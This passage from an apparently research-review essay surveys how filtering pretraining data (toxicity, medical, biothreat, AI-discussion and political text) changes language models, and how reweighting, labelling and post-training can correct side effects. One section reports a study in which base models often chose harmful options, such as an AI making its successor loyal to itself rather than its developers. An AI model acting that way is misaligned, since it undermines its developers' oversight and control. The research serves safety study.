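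Filtering did, however, improve the portrayal as measured by stereotypes. The speakers judged that 24.5 percent of the texts that survived the word list reinforced stereotypes, and the proportion was higher when the list was not applied. But the exact figure means little, because the speakers agreed about stereotypes no more often than they would by chance.

Deas and colleagues did not train a model, so none of this shows how one would write or describe African Americans. The earlier finding that GPT-4 and other models imitate some groups the way outsiders do is consistent with substitution, but that study did not vary the training data either. A direct test would be to train matched models on C4 with and without the word-list filter. Native speakers could then judge, without knowing which model was which, whether each model's dialect sounded like their own or like the dialect in advertisements.

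### The case for filtering despite the errors

People whose text is filtered out by mistake are often also targets of the abuse that filters are meant to remove. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the toxicity of what their models wrote in response to tweets in African American English and white-aligned English. With the strictest filtering, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English. The filtered model had become worse at predicting African American English, but it was apparently also less abusive towards people who write in it. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only 100 samples for each model and dialect, and even the larger fall is slightly less than two standard errors.

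Automatic scores were less favourable. The filtered model still scored as considerably more toxic when prompted with tweets in African American English, probably because the scoring classifier had the bias described above. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that the classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who trusted those scores might filter even more strictly and delete more harmless text without making the model any safer.

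Some users may also not want a chatbot to write in their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in white-aligned English. This preference weakens the complaint that filtered models rarely produce African American English, but not the complaint that they understand it badly, since users who write in it still need relevant answers.

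The benefits of filtering come from removing abuse, and a filter that left harmless posts in would keep them. The case for a reasonably accurate classifier is therefore much stronger than the case for a word list that deletes whole pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using such lists on web text. Their figures support this recommendation, since more than two thirds of the pages that C4's list deleted were not mainly sexual, although some of those were probably hateful.

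## What happens when models are retrained without the unwanted text?

Retraining a model without certain text can remove most of its specialised knowledge, but the effects on its habits and attitudes are harder to predict. Researchers have run such experiments with toxic posts, medical writing, dangerous biology and discussion of AI. Nobody appears to have removed one political source from a pretraining corpus and measured whether the model's opinions moved towards those of a neighbouring source, but the existing experiments show how a model behaves when it has to learn from the remaining text instead.

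### Toxicity filters and their side effects

The largest early set of experiments tested filters that developers already used. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two open corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some models, they deleted every C4 document that scored above a chosen limit on Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues also used.

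Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing, but they were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The strictest filter, which kept 61 percent of C4, also lowered average performance on question answering unrelated to toxicity by 2.7 percent.

The smaller size of the filtered corpora may explain part of that fall, but probably not all of it, because deleting the least toxic 8 percent of C4 raised performance by 1.7 percent. The model trained on the remaining text also recognised toxicity better than the others in the comparison.

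Filtering for quality, with a classifier that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books, improved most test scores but made the models' writing more toxic. Books may be partly responsible, since they score highly for quality but contain far more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources. They can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the highest-quality text also made the models' writing more toxic.

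### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one needed to test for substitution. They divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained nine models, each without one group. The table shows the results for five of these models, as percentage changes from a model trained on all nine groups.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity |
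|---|---|---|---|
| Social (forums and chat) | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| OpenWeb (pages shared on Reddit) | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% |

Removing Wikipedia made the model's writing more toxic, as expected if coarser sources gained influence in its place. But the increase was larger than one would estimate from the reweighting formula. Wikipedia has about half the Pile's average level of profanity, so deleting it raises the average for the remaining text by only about 1 percent. Wikipedia may make up a much larger share of the text on the test prompts' subjects, such as religion and race, which could explain the gap. The result could also be chance, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each removal.

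The tests of factual knowledge show more clearly that one source can make up for the loss of another. Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent. But performance on academic questions rose by 2.2 percent when the academic sources were removed, and fell by 5.9 percent when Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, was removed. The researchers suggest that general web pages and books cover so many subjects that much academic information remains without the academic sources.

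A model can therefore still learn a source's facts after the source is removed, if other people repeat them in the remaining text. The tests measured only whether a model's answers were right, and a political question often has no agreed right answer. A model that learned about a movement from newspapers might get every date correct and still describe the movement differently from a model that learned about it from its members.

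### The 4chan experiment

Longpre and colleagues' results suggested that developers had to choose between a model that writes toxic text and one that cannot recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that post-training changes this choice. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant while raising 4chan's share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

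As expected, more 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic, but the order reversed once the researchers tried to suppress the toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
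| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The researchers found directions in that activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed it towards the harmless side. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, especially the one trained on 4chan. But even after weak steering, which did little damage, the 4chan model was less toxic than the model trained without 4chan was after strong steering.

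With more than 10 percent 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15 percent. The researchers say developers would have to experiment to find the best share for their own models.

Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in. A rare concept therefore shares its direction with unrelated ones. For concepts i and j with directions v_i and v_j, each of length 1, they define:

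entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

The entanglement score ranges from 0, when a concept has its own direction, to 1, when it completely shares one with other concepts. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If the same holds for toxicity in a language model, training on more toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, and steering can then suppress it with little effect on other concepts.

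Tests on OLMo support part of this account. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity more accurately in the version trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean version. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in OLMo itself, so the evidence for a link between rarity and entanglement comes from the artificial model.

The experiment bears on political content because the posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The researchers trained each model from scratch, so comparing the 10 percent model with the clean one shows what happens when the board is removed and nothing replaces it. They tested toxicity, general abilities and resistance to prompts designed to force harmful answers, but not political opinions. Asking the same models political questions would show whether removing the board also changed their stances.

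### When does unfiltered text win?

Li and colleagues found a use for text that developers usually delete. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filtering at all. They took random samples of Common Crawl, applied five standard filters and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. One filter kept 13 percent of the text and another kept 2.1 percent. They did not replace the deleted text with new text, so training on filtered data repeated the remaining pages more often.

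The main measure was how well each model predicted three collections of cleaner text. On a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did better with filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough.

The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat one of the stricter filters. It needed about three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. If this trend holds for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would overtake the filter at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the researchers' estimate of 5 × 10^26 for the largest current training runs.

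Large models were also surprisingly good at ignoring rubbish. Adding documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order made small models worse but eventually improved larger ones. A simplified mathematical model in the paper offers a reason. It has to learn several tasks, and a capacity r sets how many separate patterns it can store. If the strengths of the patterns are σ_1, σ_2 and so on, in descending order, its lowest possible error is:

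error = unavoidable noise + the sum of σ_j² for every j above r

A model with enough capacity stores every pattern, so bad data stops interfering with good data. The proof assumes that a model can tell from the input which task it faces. That assumption is reasonable for shuffled words but less reasonable for political text, because opposing sources answer the same questions. A large model might recognise each forum's style and still have to choose between the forums' answers when a user asks a neutral question about immigration.

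Mohri and colleagues make a related exception for false statements. They expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France. Their results suggest that large developers will eventually filter less for quality, but not that a large model's opinions will stop depending on which sources remain.

### Medical text and its neighbours

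The best evidence about neighbouring subjects comes from an experiment on medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages, and compared three methods:

- deleting every document that a classifier labelled as medical
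- leaving medical tokens in place but not training the model to predict them
- replacing each medical token with a placeholder

All three filtering methods weakened medical knowledge, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered text predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

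Token filtering slightly reduced performance on biology questions and caused no noticeable change in other sciences or the humanities. The researchers varied how much they filtered, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently reduced biology performance less than filtering documents did.

Documents are too coarse a unit for filtering because most of them mix subjects. The document classifier labelled 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents also removed a lot of useful text. About 77 percent of all documents contained some medical tokens, so many short medical passages survived in documents about something else.

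A political filter would face the same problem, since a long news article may quote one extreme slogan. Cutting only the slogan would keep the rest of the article. But political slant often lies in what a writer chooses to mention, so it could be harder for a classifier to mark token by token than the name of a disease.

The filtered models' answers look more like substitution than their test scores do. Rathi and Radford printed answers to five randomly selected health questions, one of which was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer contained the right bacterium. The answer from the model trained without medical documents listed *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria* as causes, which cause other kinds of food poisoning. One token-filtered model's answer attributed botulism to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

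All three answers were fluent. The document-filtered model seems to have drawn on a neighbouring subject, while the token-filtered model used advice about something unrelated. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models mostly discussed low temperatures, apparently because most of their training text containing the word "cold" was about the weather. A model trained without text from a political forum might misinterpret its slogans in similar ways, either by giving them a milder group's meaning or by taking them literally. Five questions are too few to show how often these mistakes happen, and nobody traced the answers to particular training documents.

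Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model may learn refusals easily if it only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. But the token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without either immigration forum might recognise posts from both as unfamiliar but be unable to tell the harsh forum from the mild one.

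### Dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters each. They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons and would be hard to retrain to learn about them. Their stronger filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

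The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of knowledge related to biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

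The weaker filter is especially relevant to substitution because the researchers replaced documents it removed. In the last stage of training, a classifier reviewed the documents that the blocklist had caught. The researchers replaced those it rejected with others that contained blocklisted terms but passed the review, to keep the amount of science about the same. For biology, this is a sensible way to protect harmless related knowledge. If a developer did the same with the harsh immigration forum, the replacements would be posts that used its vocabulary but expressed milder views, which would give the milder forum even more influence than removal alone.

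The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data. It did not suppress the dangerous knowledge any better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess well.

### Discussion of AI

Toxicity filters target a style of writing, and biology filters target a body of facts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an outlook, a model's expectations about how AI systems behave. Much of what people write about AI, both in fiction and in AI safety research, describes machines that deceive or overpower humans. The study tested whether models learn to behave that way from reading it.

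The models used the same 6.9-billion-parameter design as those of O'Brien and colleagues. A blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, about 9.3 percent of documents in the main training stage. Documents repeated at random from the rest of the corpus replaced them. Two other models kept all the original text and received extra synthetic documents, about 1 percent of their training data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

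The researchers then gave each base model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful option. The synthetic documents covered the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Training data | First set | Second set |
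|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding positive examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding positive examples alone. The researchers note that many of the positive documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen few examples of such reasoning.

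Picking at random would give 50 percent, so the filtered model clearly preferred the harmless option despite being trained on little text about AI. Text about how employees or other people should behave may have substituted for the text that was removed. The model may also have learned a general preference for cooperative-sounding answers. Tice and colleagues did not test these explanations by removing those other kinds of text.

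The differences partly remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the original model still chose the harmful option in 34 percent of the first set, compared with 9 percent for the model given positive examples. But the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the original. The researchers suggest that this resembles the 4chan result, in which training on bad text made bad output easier to suppress later. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

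This is the closest existing parallel to filtering a subculture, but the filter removed fiction, technical writing and ordinary discussion of AI together, so it cannot show the effect of removing only one of them.

### Do the results carry over to opinions?

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering worked so well for biology because specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it. They suggest it worked less reliably for toxicity because a propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. In their tests, toxicity-filtered models from another group did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

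A political opinion involves both. To explain what the harsh forum's members want, a model needs to know their demands, slogans and leaders. If few other sources mention these, removing the forum should have much the same effect as removing medical text: the model would lose the details and might substitute those of a similar group. A model doesn't need such details to support lower immigration, and many other sources argue for it. Removing the forum might change how strongly the model favours lower immigration, but the model could still argue for it.

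The AI experiment shows that filtering can change a propensity, at least in a model's default answers. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who question whether such changes hold up under pressure. Even if filtering made a model's usual answer on immigration milder, a few harsh examples in a prompt might bring the harsher tone back.

Researchers can also spot a bad substitution more easily in toxicity and medicine than in politics. If a model says that peer pressure causes botulism, anyone can look up the cause and find the error. If it says that opponents of immigration worry about rents, that is true of some of them, so readers and fact-based tests would probably both miss what the answer leaves out.

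The effect of scale is equally uncertain. Medical filtering had more effect in larger models, so experiments with small models may understate the effect of political filtering. But Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past a filter. A large model might then reconstruct the views of a filtered-out forum from scattered quotations.

### What nobody has tested

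The table compares the experiments in this section. None of them measured political opinions.

| Experiment | Parameters | Text removed or varied | What filled the gap | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Toxic or low-quality text, or one group of sources | Nothing | Toxicity and question answering |
| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion | 4chan posts | Nothing | Toxicity before and after treatment |
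| Mohri and colleagues | 15 million to 7 billion | Text that fails standard filters | Repeats of the remaining text | Prediction of cleaner text |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical text | Placeholders, in one version | Medical and other knowledge |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dangerous biology | Repeats, plus harmless science in one version | Biological and general knowledge |
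| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Discussion of AI | Repeats of the remaining text | Choices in scenarios about AI |

The political studies measured opinions but did not remove any training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared existing models without retraining any, and other researchers added partisan text. As a result, nobody has measured a diversion share for opinions. It is unknown whether a removed source's influence spreads across the remaining sources in proportion to their shares or passes mainly to the most similar one, and whether such a shift would survive post-training.

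Cost is only part of the reason. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so repeating runs at that size is expensive. Li and colleagues trained each of their smaller models in less than 12 hours on 16 of these chips, or under 200 chip-hours. At that rate, training five models with a political forum and five without it would take fewer than 2,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of what one of the larger models needed. Models this small answer political questions inconsistently, but researchers could still measure whether removing the forum made them more likely to continue a post with the neighbouring forum's arguments.

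## How can developers limit substitution?

Developers can reweight the text that remains after filtering, label unwanted text instead of deleting it, reduce but not eliminate a source's share of a topic, add text that expresses the missing views, or correct the model in post-training. They have tested most of these methods on images or toxic language, so the effect on political substitution is mostly inferred. Reweighting fails when a filter has removed a viewpoint completely, and it can make substitution worse.

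### How OpenAI corrected a filter's side effect

OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, is the clearest case of a developer measuring and correcting a filter's side effect. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data. It set the filters to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant deleting many harmless images, because a model can learn something later more easily than it can unlearn it. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of the removed images were allowed under OpenAI's rules.

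To check the result, OpenAI ran a removal experiment. It trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters may also have been biased.

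The company used captions to measure the damage and found that filtering made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent less frequent. Relative to "man", "woman" became only about 9 percent rarer, which seems too small to explain the near-disappearance of female executives. The loss may have been larger in pictures of business, just as a source can supply a much larger share of the text on one topic than of the whole corpus.

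OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting the surviving images. It trained a classifier on equal samples of the filtered and unfiltered data to estimate which of the two an image came from, then converted the estimate into a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and it counts four times as much in training. OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, and its images for the problem prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's. The company published no figures for the images themselves. In the weighted captions, one of the two words was 1 percent rarer than before filtering and the other 1 percent more common. (The post gives the words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which was which.)

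The classifier has to be fairly crude. Every surviving image appears in both collections, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognised broad categories of image but could not reproduce the filter's exact decisions.

For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes loosening the broad filters for sex and violence and adding narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This kept more data and reduced the bias against generating women. In early tests, however, the people in the model's images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more varied people, but the rewrites sometimes added people to scenes where the user had not asked for any.

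### Would reweighting work for political text?

Suppose a filter deletes 30 of the harsh immigration forum's 40 posts and leaves the milder forum and the newspapers alone. A classifier that can recognise all three sources would produce these weights:

| Source | Posts before | Posts after | Share before | Share after | P(unfiltered) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh forum (A) | 40 | 10 | 40% | 14% | 0.74 | 2.8 |
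| Milder forum (B) | 36 | 36 | 36% | 51% | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| Newspapers (C) | 24 | 24 | 24% | 34% | 0.41 | 0.7 |

After weighting, the ten surviving posts count as much as 28, which restores A's 40 percent share. But they are probably the forum's mildest posts, so reweighting may not restore its original average stance. If the surviving posts average +0.5 instead of +0.9, the weighted average for the topic is +0.16, about half of the original +0.32.

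If the filter deletes all 40 posts, no post from A remains to receive a higher weight. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and used it to make a model trained on a large, unbalanced set of face photographs resemble a smaller reference set. The method assumes that the unbalanced data "shares the same support" as the reference data, meaning that anything that can occur in one can also occur in the other. Complete removal violates this assumption, and a classifier that recognised each source would give B and C equal weights, leaving the mixture as it was after filtering.

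A cruder classifier, one that cannot tell the two forums apart, could do more harm. Forum posts fell from 76 to 60 percent of the topic, so it would give B's posts a weight of 1.27 and the newspapers a weight of 0.6. B would then supply 76 percent of the text and the average stance would be +0.08, as in the earlier case where B takes over all of A's share. The developer would have raised B's diversion share to 100 percent while trying to restore the lost posts. DALL·E 2 did not have this problem, because OpenAI wanted ordinary pictures of women to replace sexualised ones.

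Reweighting is also meant to reproduce the unfiltered corpus, including any political lean it already had. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* suggests that general filters change a corpus's overall political content only slightly, so it would be better to target changes on particular topics than changes in the averages.

A correction can narrow the gap between two groups by making results worse for one of them. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a different reweighting scheme that developers use to make classifiers fairer. When a minority group had the higher rate of some condition, reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed. A developer who reweights political text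 should likewise check that the model has not become more balanced only by describing one side worse.

### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can keep unwanted text but label it, so that the model learns from it without treating it as an example to follow. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested this on toxic language in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided a corpus into 2,000-token passages, and the Perspective classifier rated 4.14 percent of these as toxic. For some models, they replaced the toxic passages with harmless ones. For others, they kept the toxic passages and put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most of them. They also put a corresponding sentence before most of the least toxic passages.

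Each model then continued about 100,000 prompts 25 times. Filtering reduced the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation by 17 percent. Labelling reduced it by 61 percent when the researchers put the non-toxic label before the prompt, but most of the benefit disappeared without the label. With a larger model of 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 19.6 percent for filtering and 69.5 percent for labelling.

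However, the filtered models improved slightly more than the labelled ones at detecting offensive text, which seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering weakens this ability. Replacing the removed documents may explain the difference. When Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection became 8 percent worse. Prabhumoye and colleagues also warn that Perspective's biases carry over into the labels, and that putting the toxic label before a prompt can make the model more toxic.

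It may be safer to label political text by its source than by a classifier's judgement of its slant, since the developer already knows which site each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched a normally trained one while using 33 percent less data. Scrambled domain names also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping text from the same source.

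The labels also gave Gao and colleagues some control over the finished model. Putting Wikipedia's address before the model's output made that output less toxic. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 percent when given a trivia site's address and 53.6 percent when given 4chan's. They did not test political opinions, but if labels can separate political communities in the same way, a model could describe the harsh forum without drawing on the milder forum's views, and a developer could still steer its ordinary answers away from both.

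Large developers already label training data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that Google marked part of the training data for PaLM 2 by toxicity score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a production model whose developers labelled training text with its type, language, subject and source. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites research in which labels helped only when a prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it belonged to.

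One experiment has tested labels on political text, though in post-training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on articles written from four political positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They tested the resulting models on Anthropic's paired prompts, using a label that had not appeared in training to ask for unbiased answers.

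| Version | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Original model, no slanted articles | 82.0% |
| Slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted articles, random labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels restored almost half of the even-handedness lost through training on the slanted articles. The comparison with random labels shows that the labels' information mattered, not just the extra words. But a Claude model wrote the articles and another graded the answers, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. The model trained without the slanted articles was still the most even-handed, although it refused far more often.

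### Downweighting a source and adding missing views

A developer who thinks a forum has too much influence on one topic can reduce its share of that topic without removing it. If a source has a topic share of a and the developer wants a share of s, the source's text on that topic should keep this fraction of its weight:

fraction kept = s(1 − a) / (a(1 − s))

To reduce the harsh forum from 40 to 20 percent of the immigration text, the developer would keep 37.5 percent of the forum's weight. The average stance would fall from +0.32 to +0.13. The average of the right-leaning text would fall from +0.62 to +0.48, compared with +0.30 if the developer removed the forum entirely. Because part of the forum would remain, the model would still learn that some opponents of immigration want mass expulsions.

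*ToReMi* (2025) proposes adjusting weights by topic during training, partly because fixed filters can discard valuable data and introduce biases. Topic weights alone would not solve this problem, since raising or lowering the weight of all text about immigration leaves each source's share of that text unchanged. The developer has to set a weight for each combination of topic and source. If a weight is too low, a small source could also fall below the threshold at which a model remembers it.

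If developers keep some harsh posts, the model might imitate them, but the 4chan experiment suggests that developers can suppress toxic output more easily when the model has trained on some toxic text.

Developers can instead remove the harsh forum and add text that makes its case without the insults. Adding stories about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices more than removing discussion of AI did, so adding text can have a strong effect. But the new text has to argue for the view that was removed. A civil argument for mass expulsion by someone who supports it would do this, while an essay calling for lower quotas would only strengthen the milder forum's position. Having a language model write the text is cheaper but may produce a caricature. Developers could also train models on different sources and combine their answers, an approach suggested by Feng and colleagues' ensemble of partisan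 models.

### Correcting the model in post-training

Developers can also leave the corpus alone and train the finished model to treat opposing sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Political Consistency Training. It targets differences that are hard to notice in a single answer, such as adding caveats to only one side's case.

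The researchers measure two qualities using matched subjects such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Sentiment consistency is high when a model uses similar framing and rhetoric for both subjects. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of all the answers. The researchers train for both because a model can do well on the first measure by hedging everything, or on the second by arguing whatever the user wants.

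For each training topic on framing, another model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A judging model gives the highest balance score to an answer midway between the two, and the reward is:

reward = balance score × helpfulness score

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer that is balanced but useless earns nothing. Separate prompts reward helpfulness alone.

About 1,000 training prompts in total produced large gains in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba:

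| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on all three measures. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best of the others on the first two, with 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 to score the first two measures, so the model's results on those two did not simply come from training against the same judge. A simpler remedy, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, worked less well. It raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness by about as much.

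This is the strongest evidence that developers can correct a model's political behaviour with few resources, but it does not show that post-training reverses substitution. The researchers did not filter the training data. As with other tests of even-handedness, balanced answers can still omit a viewpoint.

The examples that define balance could have the same gap. Suppose the left-leaning example scores −0.6. If the right-leaning example reflects both forums, it scores +0.62 and the midpoint is about 0. If the model that writes the examples learned only from the milder forum, the right-leaning example scores +0.3 and the midpoint moves to −0.15. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that lopsided examples would distort what the model learns as balanced. Their topics come mainly from American and other Western politics, and they tested only single answers, not long conversations.

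### Should developers filter viewpoints at all?

The best argument for filtering is that it prevents harms that later training may not. Anyone can retrain an open model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of their biology filter were hard to undo by retraining. Quality filters also often improve a model's test scores. For these reasons, a developer could reasonably filter out a forum that mixes political argument with threats and instructions for violence.

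But that protection may not extend to political outlooks, which are more like toxicity than precise knowledge. Developers may also get much of the benefit without deleting arguments. They could try token filtering like Rathi and Radford's to cut a forum's threats while keeping its arguments for lower immigration. The two students who reviewed sentences for Stranisci and colleagues wanted to remove 17 for slanted framing and defended 54 as political viewpoints. This suggests that readers often object to losing a view they may not share.

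A stronger objection to filtering viewpoints is that censors can use the same tools. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that these methods work equally well whatever values their users choose. China's internet regulator, for example, reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread abroad, because a company may apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions.

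One reply is that governments can censor AI without these methods, for instance by banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies limit what governments can demand. Ball and Hackemann respond that legal protection depends on whether a state is willing and able to enforce it, and that American free-speech law may protect a private company that slants its own model. They want alignment research to continue because it also prevents serious harm, and they call for outside audits, better tests for missing information, and competition between models with different outlooks.

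Their warning also applies to the remedies for substitution. A censor could delete a radical opposition movement's writing from the training data, use crude reweighting to amplify a tame movement's writing, and produce a model that still looks balanced on a left-right test. Refusing to develop such remedies would not prevent this, because the filters already exist. The risk is a reason to test for particular viewpoints as well as overall balance.

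Others ask only that developers disclose what their corpora contain, which leaves the choice of text to the developer and lets outsiders judge the result. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often their filters flag text about different groups. The European Union's AI Act already requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content.

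Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

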